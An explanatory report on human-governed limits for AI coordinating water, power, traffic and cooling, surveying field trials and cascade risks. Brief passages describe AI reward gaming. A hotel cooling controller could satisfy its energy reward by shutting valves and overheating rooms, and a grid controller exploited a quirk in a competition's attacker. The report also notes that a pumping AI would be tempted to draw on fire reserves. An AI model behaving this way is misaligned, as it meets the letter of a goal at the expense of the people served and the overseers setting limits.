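# Human-Governed Limits on AI Systems That Coordinate City Infrastructure

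## What AI coordination of infrastructure is and what a limit on it consists of

An AI coordinator consists of one or more AI systems that set or adjust how one or more physical services operate, such as a water supply, a power grid or a network of traffic signals. It might choose when pumps run, how much power a battery releases or how long a signal stays green. Limits on an AI coordinator are rules people write about which data it may read, which actions it may take and which physical conditions its actions must preserve.

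Most infrastructure has run automatically for decades without AI. An AI coordinator is added to a chain of older sensors, controllers and control-room software, and many of the points where people can limit it are in that older equipment.

### How control of a physical service works

Operational technology consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, which changes the process. Loops can nest, so that the result of one loop determines the setpoint of another.

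A water utility might have a station that pumps water up to a tank, from which gravity feeds a few hundred homes. A sensor reads the depth of water in the tank. A local controller starts the pumps when the depth falls to a lower setpoint and stops them when it rises to an upper one. Control-room software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), connects this station to the utility's others. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends out new setpoints as needed. Higher in the control hierarchy, engineers plan maintenance, and office staff forecast demand and buy electricity.

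Engineers commonly sort these layers with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies use a version with levels 0 to 5 in their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table applies those levels to the pumping station and adds the established and potential AI uses that the guidance lists.

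| Purdue level | At the pumping station | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth sensor, flow meter, pump motors, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that switches the pumps | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA software and operators' screens | Models that find early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
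| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings, maintenance planning for all stations | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Demand planning, electricity purchasing, billing | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of operational data |

Of the two kinds of AI in the table, machine-learning models that learn patterns from measurements to predict a number or flag an anomaly typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which take in and produce text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data copied out of the control network. This is partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question and can produce plausible falsehoods. CISA says such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A commentary in the trade publication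 CyberScoop describes a hypothetical water treatment plant where a model misreads odd sensor values and makes a recommendation that ends up changing the chemical dose.

An agent is software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. In the Stuttgart doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) describes how an agent that uses a language model works. The agent receives a task and a description of the system's current state, both as text. A prompt template supplies its standing instructions. The model responds in text, which ordinary software converts into a structured command.

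Xia places a digital twin between the agent and the machinery. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date with measurements, that engineers use to predict what an action would do. In Xia's design, the twin also provides the agent with the equipment's current state and a set of functions to call. This is a natural place for a limit, because an agent that can reach the pumps only through a short list of functions cannot issue any other command. But if the twin is inaccurate, the agent will plan for a system that differs from the real one. Xia names the need for precise digital representations as a limitation of the design, along with the continued need for people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

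Xia's prototypes place language models closer to machinery than CISA's table does, though in industrial automation rather than a city service. The boundary between the office levels and the control levels may shift. In a notice about separate guidance on agents, CISA (2026) said agents are increasingly present in "mission-critical environments" and listed privilege escalation, where software gains access nobody intended it to have, among the risks.

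### Four degrees of autonomy

The level at which an AI coordinator sits does not settle how much it may do there. Suppose it forecasts a hot day and calculates that the station should fill its tank earlier than usual. It could have any of four degrees of autonomy:

- It advises. The AI recommends a new setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it.
- It acts after approval. The AI prepares the command, which waits at an approval gate until a named person authorises it.
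- It acts under supervision. The AI sends the command itself while an operator watches and can interrupt or reverse it.
- It acts alone. The AI sends the command and no person routinely follows what it does.

Advice and approval look alike to the operator, who says yes in both cases, but they require different technical access. An AI that only advises can work with read-only access to data, whereas one that acts after approval has a technical path to the equipment, which the approval gate blocks until a person agrees.

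When oversight moves from approval to supervision, the AI's actions go ahead unless the operator intervenes, rather than waiting for the operator's consent. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat this as the crucial distinction in human oversight of critical infrastructure. They would require approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and accept supervision for steady operation. They reserve full automation for routine work and for tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. CISA is wary of any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

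Sharma and Pursiainen's list of four differs from the one above by leaving out advice and adding "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI operates within them. This role is compatible with every degree of autonomy, but it matters most when an AI acts alone, because limits fixed in advance then replace much of the supervision. One coordinator can also have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. For example, it might change pump times under supervision but need approval before closing a main valve.

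### Coordination within a service and across services

Coordination within a service means adjusting several parts of one service to each other. Electricity services have long needed it. NIST explains that the system controlling a power station has to exchange information with the system controlling the grid so that output matches demand. A water utility also coordinates its parts when it decides which of its stations should fill which tank.

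Coordination across services means choosing actions in one service while taking account of their effects on another. An AI coordinator might delay pumping during a power shortage, which would reduce demand on the grid but leave less water in the tank. A weaker form of this already exists. The Washington State Department of Health's *Water System Design Manual* (2020) mentions reservoirs that fill at night, when energy can cost less. In that arrangement, the water utility responds to a price and keeps control of its own pumps. Under shared coordination, one system would balance the needs of both services, and somebody would have to decide how much stored water to give up to relieve the grid.

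It is not obvious who should make that decision, since different public bodies and private companies often run the services concerned. A city-wide AI system that coordinates services across all these organisations is still a proposal, with no documented deployment. *AI & Cities* (Koseki, Jameson and colleagues, 2022), a report from UN-Habitat and the Mila research institute, covers urban uses of AI sector by sector, including energy, mobility and water. It also distinguishes an AI system, usually a single application, from an "AI ecosystem", a network of AIs that interact. A city could acquire an AI ecosystem without anyone planning it if its power, water and traffic operators each adopted AI and the systems began to respond to one another.

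### The six parts of a limit

Software cannot check an aim such as "keep enough water for fires." A usable limit has six parts: the quantity it bounds, the threshold, who set the threshold, what enforces it, what happens when the quantity reaches the threshold, and what record people keep.

The tank at the pumping station shows how much lies behind a single threshold. The formulas and minimum values below come from the Washington manual, while the town is invented. It has 400 homes, pumps that deliver 200 gallons a minute, and a tank in which each foot of depth holds 10,000 gallons. From the bottom up, the water divides into layers:

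- Dead storage, 0 to 2 feet. This water is too low to reach every customer at the minimum pressure.
- Standby storage, 2 to 10 feet. It covers breakdowns and contamination. The manual recommends at least 200 gallons for each household equivalent, which gives 400 × 200 = 80,000 gallons.
- Fire reserve, 10 to 22 feet. The volume is the required flow multiplied by its duration. A flow of 1,000 gallons a minute for 120 minutes needs 120,000 gallons.
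- Equalising storage, 22 to 23.5 feet. It covers the hours when demand exceeds what the pumps deliver. The formula is (peak demand − pump supply) × 150 minutes, so a peak of 300 gallons a minute needs (300 − 200) × 150 = 15,000 gallons.
- Operational storage, 23.5 to 25 feet. The pumps start at the bottom of this band and stop at the top.

The fire reserve must not shrink in ordinary use, so the threshold is 22 feet, the top of that layer. Written out in full, with provisions for an AI coordinator added, the limit could look like this:

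| Part | For this tank |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Depth of water in feet, from the tank's sensor |
| Threshold | 22 feet |
| Who set it | The local fire authority chose the flow and duration; the utility's engineer converted them into a depth |
| What enforces it | A runtime check, which is software outside the AI, rejects any proposal to start the pumps later than 23.5 feet |
| What happens at the threshold | An alarm sounds, all pumps start, and the AI can no longer change this tank's setpoints until an operator restores its permission |
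| Record | Time, depth, the AI's recent proposals, the result of each check, and the operator who responded |

The check acts at 23.5 feet rather than 22 because the tank can fall another 1.5 feet during a busy period, even with the pumps already running. In general, a limit on what the AI may propose has to be tighter than the physical limit it protects, by however much the system can move before a correction takes effect.

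Some places already require some of the hardware for such a limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Level Controls* rule requires water tanks to have level controls, level indicators, and warnings or alarms for overflow and low level. But if a sensor sticks, the limit can appear to hold while the tank drains. CISA recommends that staff learn to validate AI outputs against alternative sensors, and a second depth gauge would similarly let them check the first.

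Who set the threshold matters as much as how it was calculated. A rule published by the Washington State Legislature allows standby storage and the fire reserve to share the same water, with the larger of the two volumes as the minimum. In this tank, the shared reserve would be 120,000 gallons, running from 2 to 14 feet, and the threshold would drop by 8 feet. The design would still have to keep 20 pounds per square inch of pressure throughout the system during a fire, and the manual calls for the fire authority's written consent. An AI coordinator looking for cheaper pumping schedules would have reason to use those 8 feet, but it could not tell from sensor readings whether the fire authority had consented.

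The response to a low tank needs similar care. The depth is supposed to fall below 22 feet during a fire because the reserve is meant for firefighting. Starting every pump helps whether the cause is a fire or a bad pumping schedule. Closing the tank's outlet would stop the depth from falling further, but it would also cut off the fire crew's water.

One tank also needs more than one limit. The manual generally allows a pump motor six starts an hour, and it gives a minimum operational band equal to the pumping rate multiplied by 2.5 minutes. This figure comes from the worst case, when homes draw water at half the pumping rate *Q* and the pumps cycle most often. A band of volume *V* then takes 2*V*/*Q* minutes to empty and the same to refill, or 4*V*/*Q* in all. Six starts an hour leave ten minutes for each cycle, so *V* = 2.5*Q*, which is 500 gallons here. An AI that narrowed the band to follow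 electricity prices minute by minute could wear out the motors even if it never drew on the fire reserve.

### Transparent to whom

CISA distinguishes explainability, which concerns why an AI made a particular decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system works and whether its development and operation are open to view. Neither definition specifies who gets to see a limit, which can be visible to operators, regulators or residents.

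Operators need information while they can still act on it. For the tank, that means the current depth, the setpoint in force, the change the AI proposes and how close that change comes to the threshold. A regulator works over months and needs the authority behind each threshold, the test results and a log of every proposal and breach. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps and giving the AI an identity distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines.

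CISA's guidance focuses on operators, engineers and auditors and contains little about the public. Residents want to know whether an AI has any control over their water, what it may not do, who is accountable for it and how often the limits have failed. They rarely need the controller's settings, and publishing everything would be risky, since CISA counts network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information among the data most valuable to attackers. The utility could publish that its tank holds two hours of water for firefighting, along with the name of the authority that required it and the date of every breach, without revealing how to reach the pumps.

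## Experiments and deployments in energy, water, food and mobility

AI controls some physical services today, one service at a time, and the strength of the evidence depends on where each system ran. In a simulation, the AI acts on a computer model. In shadow mode, it reads live data from real equipment and logs what it would do, without controlling the equipment. In a field trial, it controls real equipment for a limited period, and in routine operation it keeps that control. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) treats results from these settings as different levels of evidence. Simulation results describe the computer model, and only a pilot with the AI in control can show the actual effect on comfort or energy use.

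Many of the systems below use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. For a cooling plant, the reward might be the negative of the energy used in the past five minutes, so that using less energy earns a higher reward.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff carried out the recommendations, and Google reported that this cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Other researchers later criticised that figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

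The next version controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had found that carrying out and supervising the recommendations by hand took too much work. Google therefore stopped requiring human approval for each action and relied on other limits, including eight safety mechanisms. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Software checked each chosen action against limits the operators had written, and the data centre's own control system checked it again. Operators could switch back to the ordinary rule-based automation at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of operating conditions than it might have, accepting smaller savings.

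By Google's measure, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the AI system launched and about 30% below it nine months later. This comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI, because equipment and maintenance may also have changed.

Later trials in commercial buildings had a stronger design. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm on two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus. The other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane Technologies, which supplied the existing controls. The AI went through the same cycle every five minutes:

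1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were running.
2. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings. All of them obeyed fixed limits on what the AI could command.
3. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy the plant would use after each action. They also predicted 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures, that had limits of their own.
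4. The AI removed every action that seemed likely to break one of those 24 limits.
5. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried a less certain action in order to learn from the result.
6. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the action before passing it to the equipment.

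The fourth step includes a margin for error. The networks all learned from the same data but started from different random values, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. If *μ* is their average prediction, *σ* the spread of their predictions, *u* the upper limit and *α* a caution setting, an action passes only if *μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 46°F and *α* is 1. An action with a predicted temperature of 45°F passes if the spread is 0.5°F, because the sum is 45.5°F, but fails if the spread is 1.5°F, because the sum is 46.5°F. The AI therefore has less freedom in conditions that were rare in the training data, where the networks tend to disagree more.

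Luo and colleagues alternated the AI daily with Trane's rule-based controller to separate its effect from the weather's. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, the AI used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one and 13% less at the other. These figures come from the developers, but the rule-based controller was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trials. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the AI has fewer choices when equipment is running close to its maximum.

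The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions as well as the 24 on the resulting conditions. The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could say whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never needed to define every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, so the researchers had to ask the managers which limits were necessary. The AI could only predict whether an action would keep conditions within their limits, and it sometimes broke those limits, about as often as the existing controller did.

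*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as two live experiments; they were not a lasting deployment. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own core algorithm as similar to the one Google used.

Meta provides a clearer case of routine use. Its engineers first described their approach in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). They built a physics-based simulator of a data centre, including its weather, server load and cooling equipment, and trained the AI in it so that they would not have to experiment on live servers. In *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), Meta reports that a pilot at one data centre cut the energy used by supply fans by an average of 20% and water use by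 4%. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres.

Ali and colleagues' hotel controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 cooling units, without moving any valves, so it has no energy results yet. Fixed code already prevents any valve from moving more than 10 percentage points in a five-minute cycle, and nothing the AI learns can relax that rule. To measure any savings, the researchers also built a separate model that estimates how much energy a hotel would have used under its ordinary controls. The model predicted total energy use over a 46-day test period to within 0.07%.

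Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that the double-digit savings reported for data centres are not always comparable, and that operators may learn little from them about their own facilities. Savings vary widely even among real installations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre where the AI had learned from recorded data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

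### Power grids

Each line on a transmission grid can carry only so much power. If a line overloads and disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. Operators can relieve an overload by changing how much each generator produces, which costs money. They can also change how lines connect inside substations, which redirects power through existing equipment. Grid operators have looked to AI for help because the number of possible connections is enormous.

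Most of the evidence comes from a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019 (*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, 2020). Contestants write software that runs a simulated grid, because reinforcement learning needs trial and error, which nobody can allow on a physical grid.

The simulated grids have grown. The first had 20 lines and 5 generators, and contestants' software had to keep it running for several days in five-minute steps. Reinforcement learning produced the best results in that round, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 2026 grid had 186 lines and 62 generators. That round was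 part of AI4REALNET, a European research collaboration that develops AI for operating real-world networks.

One of the five top-ranked entries in 2026 used no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that generates possible actions, simulates each over the next ten minutes and selects the best. The competition's rules allowed the controller to reconfigure at most one substation and switch one line per region in each five-minute step. It kept the grid running for a full week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios. The team also tried adding learned components in three roles and detected no benefit from any. One of these, a policy that chose actions directly, performed worse after training than before.

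Part of the controller's success came from a quirk of the competition. The simulated attacker disconnects lines, but it cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. In 764 practice scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker free to choose another target could exploit the missing line, because the grid would have less spare capacity.

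The same practice runs offer some evidence for checking an AI's proposals before acting on them. An existing optimisation program, running alone, completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most of its failures involved changes in output that the generators could not deliver. The full controller simulates the program's proposals before using them, and removing the program from it reduced completions from 706 to 631. The full controller has many other components, so its better results cannot be attributed to the check alone.

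Other grid experiments remain small. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI on a grid with 14 connection points while a second program disturbed its data. The AI kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without the disturbance. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) also used a 14-substation grid. Most such research also assumes that a single AI controls the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for several AIs at once, because control of real grids is often decentralised.

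#### Tools that advise grid operators

On real grids, AI mostly advises. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool that recommends substation changes for the following day to the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. Its first version covered nine substations in a congested part of the grid. Using grid models and forecasts, TenneT and its partners predicted that a plan with only a few switching actions could often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

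The tool can find 20 to 30 different plans for each day, but operators would have to understand every unfamiliar plan before using it. The AI was therefore limited by how much operators could absorb, as well as by what the grid could withstand. TenneT began with a fixed shortlist, which engineers would update perhaps once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators. The tool shows how each plan on the list would perform the next day, and an operator chooses.

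TenneT has also studied an exact method for finding the best plans. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, used real data from the Dutch grid. For one very congested day, their method calculated every best trade-off between line loading and three measures of how much the plan disturbed the normal layout. This took less than three minutes, not counting the time to calculate the power flows. The method found plans with few switching actions and no predicted overloads. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate plans, had missed them. The calculations used a simplified model of power flow, so engineers would still need to check a plan for voltage and stability. They can also compare learned methods against the exact one.

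Great Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed software that optimises grid connections and found that current products remain "confined to test environments or limited control room support."

#### Language-model assistants

Researchers have also built grid assistants around large language models, increasingly so since 2023. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a strict division of work in which the language model interprets the request and chooses the tools, conventional engineering software does the calculations, and a separate check tests the answer against physical and operating limits. If the answer fails and the assistant cannot repair it, the operator receives a failure message instead of a number.

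Rojas and colleagues compared this design with a language model working alone. In a test of electric-car charging schedules, the model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much charging demand unmet. In another test, the assistant repaired 17 of 39 simulated grids that went outside their limits after equipment failed, and it reduced total violations by 52.3%. These results are useful for an assistant, but an operator would still have to deal with the other 22 cases.

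*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a connector that lets AI agents run grid simulations for planning studies rather than live control. The paper's requirements for industrial use include human oversight, traceability and role-based access rights.

*Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that leading language models did poorly when the Electric Power Research Institute tested them on engineering questions, though OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Testing a whole assistant, rather than just the model's knowledge, is the more lasting difficulty. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap between research benchmarks and the requirements of real operations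 in power systems and the three other engineering fields it surveys.

### Water

Less field evidence on learned control has been published for water than for cooling. One of the better-known examples of automated coordination is the sewer system in South Bend, Indiana, which the city fitted with sensors and automatic valves that hold back stormwater where pipes have room. The city and its contractor reported that overflows of sewage and rainwater fell by more than 70%. The system optimises flows with rules and calculations rather than reinforcement learning. The sensors also helped crews find blockages, so better maintenance probably accounts for part of the improvement.

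Reinforcement learning for stormwater has mostly stayed in simulation. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained an AI to operate the valves of storage basins over thousands of simulated storms. It controlled a single basin very effectively, but controlling several basins across four square kilometres was harder, took far more computing and depended heavily on the design of the neural network. Performance also varied greatly with how the researchers defined the reward. The difficulty of moving from one basin to several connected ones matters for any plan to coordinate a whole city.

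*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua and colleagues, 2023) used methods from reinforcement learning to predict sensor readings at a drinking-water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. The AI did not control the plant, but the paper presented prediction as a step towards automation. It also described how the data changed with the seasons and with the way operators ran the plant. A controller would face the same changes, and a wrong prediction could then affect the water.

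### Food

Greenhouses have produced some of the clearest comparisons between AI and skilled people. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands held in 2018. Five teams each grew cucumbers for four months in a 96-square-metre compartment. Their AI systems remotely chose setpoints for heating, ventilation, lighting, carbon dioxide and irrigation, and an ordinary greenhouse computer operated the equipment. Experienced growers managed another compartment by hand.

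One of the five teams made a higher net profit than the growers. In a second challenge, with cherry tomatoes, the winning team also made more profit than the growers. The university, rather than the teams, ran the experiments and measured the harvests. Each team had only one compartment, so small differences between compartments could have affected the ranking. People still tended the plants, so the AI controlled only the growing conditions.

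Irrigation trials have been smaller still. In *DRLIC*, Ding and Du (2022) used reinforcement learning to water six almond trees for 15 days. A separate model predicted how each watering decision would change soil moisture, and the system substituted a more cautious action if the AI's choice seemed unsafe. The system reduced water use by up to 9.52% compared with a common irrigation method. Ding and Du measured the saving themselves, and the trial was too short to show any effect on the harvest.

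Cold stores are another candidate, because a well-insulated warehouse can cool its contents when electricity is cheap and let them warm slightly when it is expensive. But there is little published field evidence on what learned control achieves in cold stores or in distributing food around a city. Greenhouse results cannot fill that gap, because food distribution depends on vehicles, shops and orders that no single operator controls.

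### Traffic signals

Adaptive traffic signals change their timing in response to the vehicles they detect. Some, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Surtrac, plan ahead without learning. Surtrac's software at each junction schedules green time for approaching vehicles and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, tested the system at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Average travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40% compared with the existing timing plans. The developers measured these changes by driving set routes before and after they switched the system on.

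Claims for Hangzhou's City Brain are harder to assess. The Chinese technology company Alibaba and the city government launched the system in 2016 to adjust traffic signals using data from cameras and other sources. Reports credited it with a 15% increase in traffic speed in parts of one district, and noted that Hangzhou had fallen from 5th to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI, since Hangzhou was also expanding its metro during this period. The ranking also depends on congestion in other cities, and it came from AutoNavi, a mapping company that Alibaba owns.

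Google's Green Light gives the AI much less authority. It analyses driving patterns from Google Maps and recommends changes to signal timing, and city engineers decide whether to make them. In 2023 Google said the system was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities, and that early results indicated stops could fall by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. Both percentages are maximums reported by the company that supplies the recommendations and the traffic data. An independent test would need before-and-after counts at junctions with the new timing and at similar ones without it.

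Many simulation studies have tested traffic signals controlled by reinforcement learning, but few field trials have been published. In the field, the AI usually has a narrow role. Signal equipment enforces minimum green times and prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, whatever timing the software outputs.

### What the results share and why gains may shrink

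The systems with measured gains have narrow goals, such as using less energy or reducing waiting time at a few junctions. This makes success easier to measure, but an AI can meet a narrow goal in an unwelcome way. Ali and colleagues found that their hotel controller, if rewarded for using less energy than its target, could earn the reward by closing the cooling valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable, so they removed that reward. In most of the other systems, too, people decided beforehand what the AI must not sacrifice to meet its goal, and its choices passed through conventional equipment before reaching the machinery.

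Good simulators help, but not every field result depended on one. Meta trained its controller in a physics-based simulator. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and learned from the chiller plants themselves, which was slow because a day of operation yielded only about 300 examples.

A simulator built from past records can mislead an AI about cause and effect. The first version of Ali and colleagues' hotel controller learned from such a simulator. In the records, cooling valves tended to be open when rooms were hot, because the existing controls opened them in response to the heat. For some units, the simulator treated the open valve as the cause of the heat. For most, moving the simulated valve had no effect. The researchers eventually abandoned the simulator, and the second version learns directly from recorded sequences of conditions, actions and results.

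Luo and colleagues had a related problem because the old chiller controls had rarely varied many of their settings. The neural networks could therefore predict energy use well on historical data without using those settings, and a model like that is useless for deciding what to change. The team tested whether the models responded to changed settings as engineers expected, and favored data from periods when the AI was in control.

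Real equipment also changes after an AI is trained. In the chiller plants, dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the machines less efficient, and cleaning restored their performance at once. Temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when staff recalibrated the sensors. An AI that performed well in one season might therefore need new data, and possibly new limits, in the next.

Field results can look better than simulated ones, partly because field tests and simulations often use different baselines. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that Silvestri and colleagues developed for a real building. In simulation, it matched an idealised controller's temperature control but used 29% more energy. Over a two-month cooling season in the building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using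 more energy. The field result looks much better largely because a rule-based controller is easier to beat than an idealised one.

A real saving can also shrink when the measurement covers a larger area. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) examines trials in which an AI or other advanced controller manages only some of a building's rooms. If the controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. Researchers who measure only the first room miss that extra energy use.

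For two areas with the same, slowly changing energy price, the size of the error has a simple formula:

*error ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀*

Here *α₁₂* is how readily heat passes between the controlled area and the rest of the building, and *α₁₀* is the same measure for the controlled area and the outdoors. If heat passes through the inside walls twice as readily as through the outside walls, the error is twice the true saving, so the reported saving is three times the true one. If a room has no outside walls, none of the reported saving is real.

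Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building during a five-day cold spell. Controlling the heating in a quarter of the building cut that quarter's heating cost by 18%, from $10.17 to $8.34. But heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved only $0.62, about 1.5% of its bill. Of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, only 34 involved control of the whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat moving between the controlled rooms and neighbouring ones.

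## How AI decisions in one service affect the others

City services affect each other, so an AI coordinator can stay within every limit on its own service and still cause another service to break one. When a water utility delays pumping, it changes the load on the grid, and a power cut can disable the traffic signals that human and AI drivers rely on. Similarly, heat that leaks between rooms can cancel out an apparent energy saving in one of them.

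### How services depend on one another

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted these connections into four types:

- Physical: one service needs what another produces. Pumps need electricity, and many power stations need cooling water.
- Cyber: one service needs data that another carries. Operators who lose their telecoms link can no longer read the sensors at remote stations.
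- Geographic: equipment shares a location. A burst water main can flood the power cables and optical fibre under the same street.
- Logical: the connection runs through rules, prices or people's decisions. If cheap electricity starts at 11 p.m., pumps and car chargers may all switch on at 11 p.m., although no cable or data link joins them.

They also described how failures spread. In a cascade, a failure in one service directly disables part of another. In an escalation, trouble in one service makes a separate problem elsewhere worse or slower to repair. Services can also fail together from a common cause, such as an earthquake. Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and information technology as the usual hubs of escalation, and warn that an AI failure can spread far beyond where it began.

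Two networks that depend on each other can be much weaker than either would be alone. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this with two random networks of equal size, which could represent a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node in one network has a partner in the other, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. Damage to one network can therefore set off rounds of failure that pass back and forth between the two.

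If each node has *k* links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial damage. For the paired networks, the threshold is about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before the core disappears, but the pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes in just one network fail. Real services differ from the model because engineers do not connect equipment at random and many sites have batteries or generators for short failures.

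### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo's cars do not coordinate other services, but records of that day show in unusual detail how AI decisions in one service disrupted others.

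Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city gave its account in February in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table also takes PG&E's timeline of the fire from KTVU's *San Francisco power outage* and the time of full restoration from PG&E (2025).

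| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 1 p.m. | Fire breaks out at the substation | KTVU |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have power cuts | Waymo |
| About 4 p.m. | The outage peaks when PG&E switches off equipment so that firefighters can work safely | KTVU |
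| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for remote help rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |
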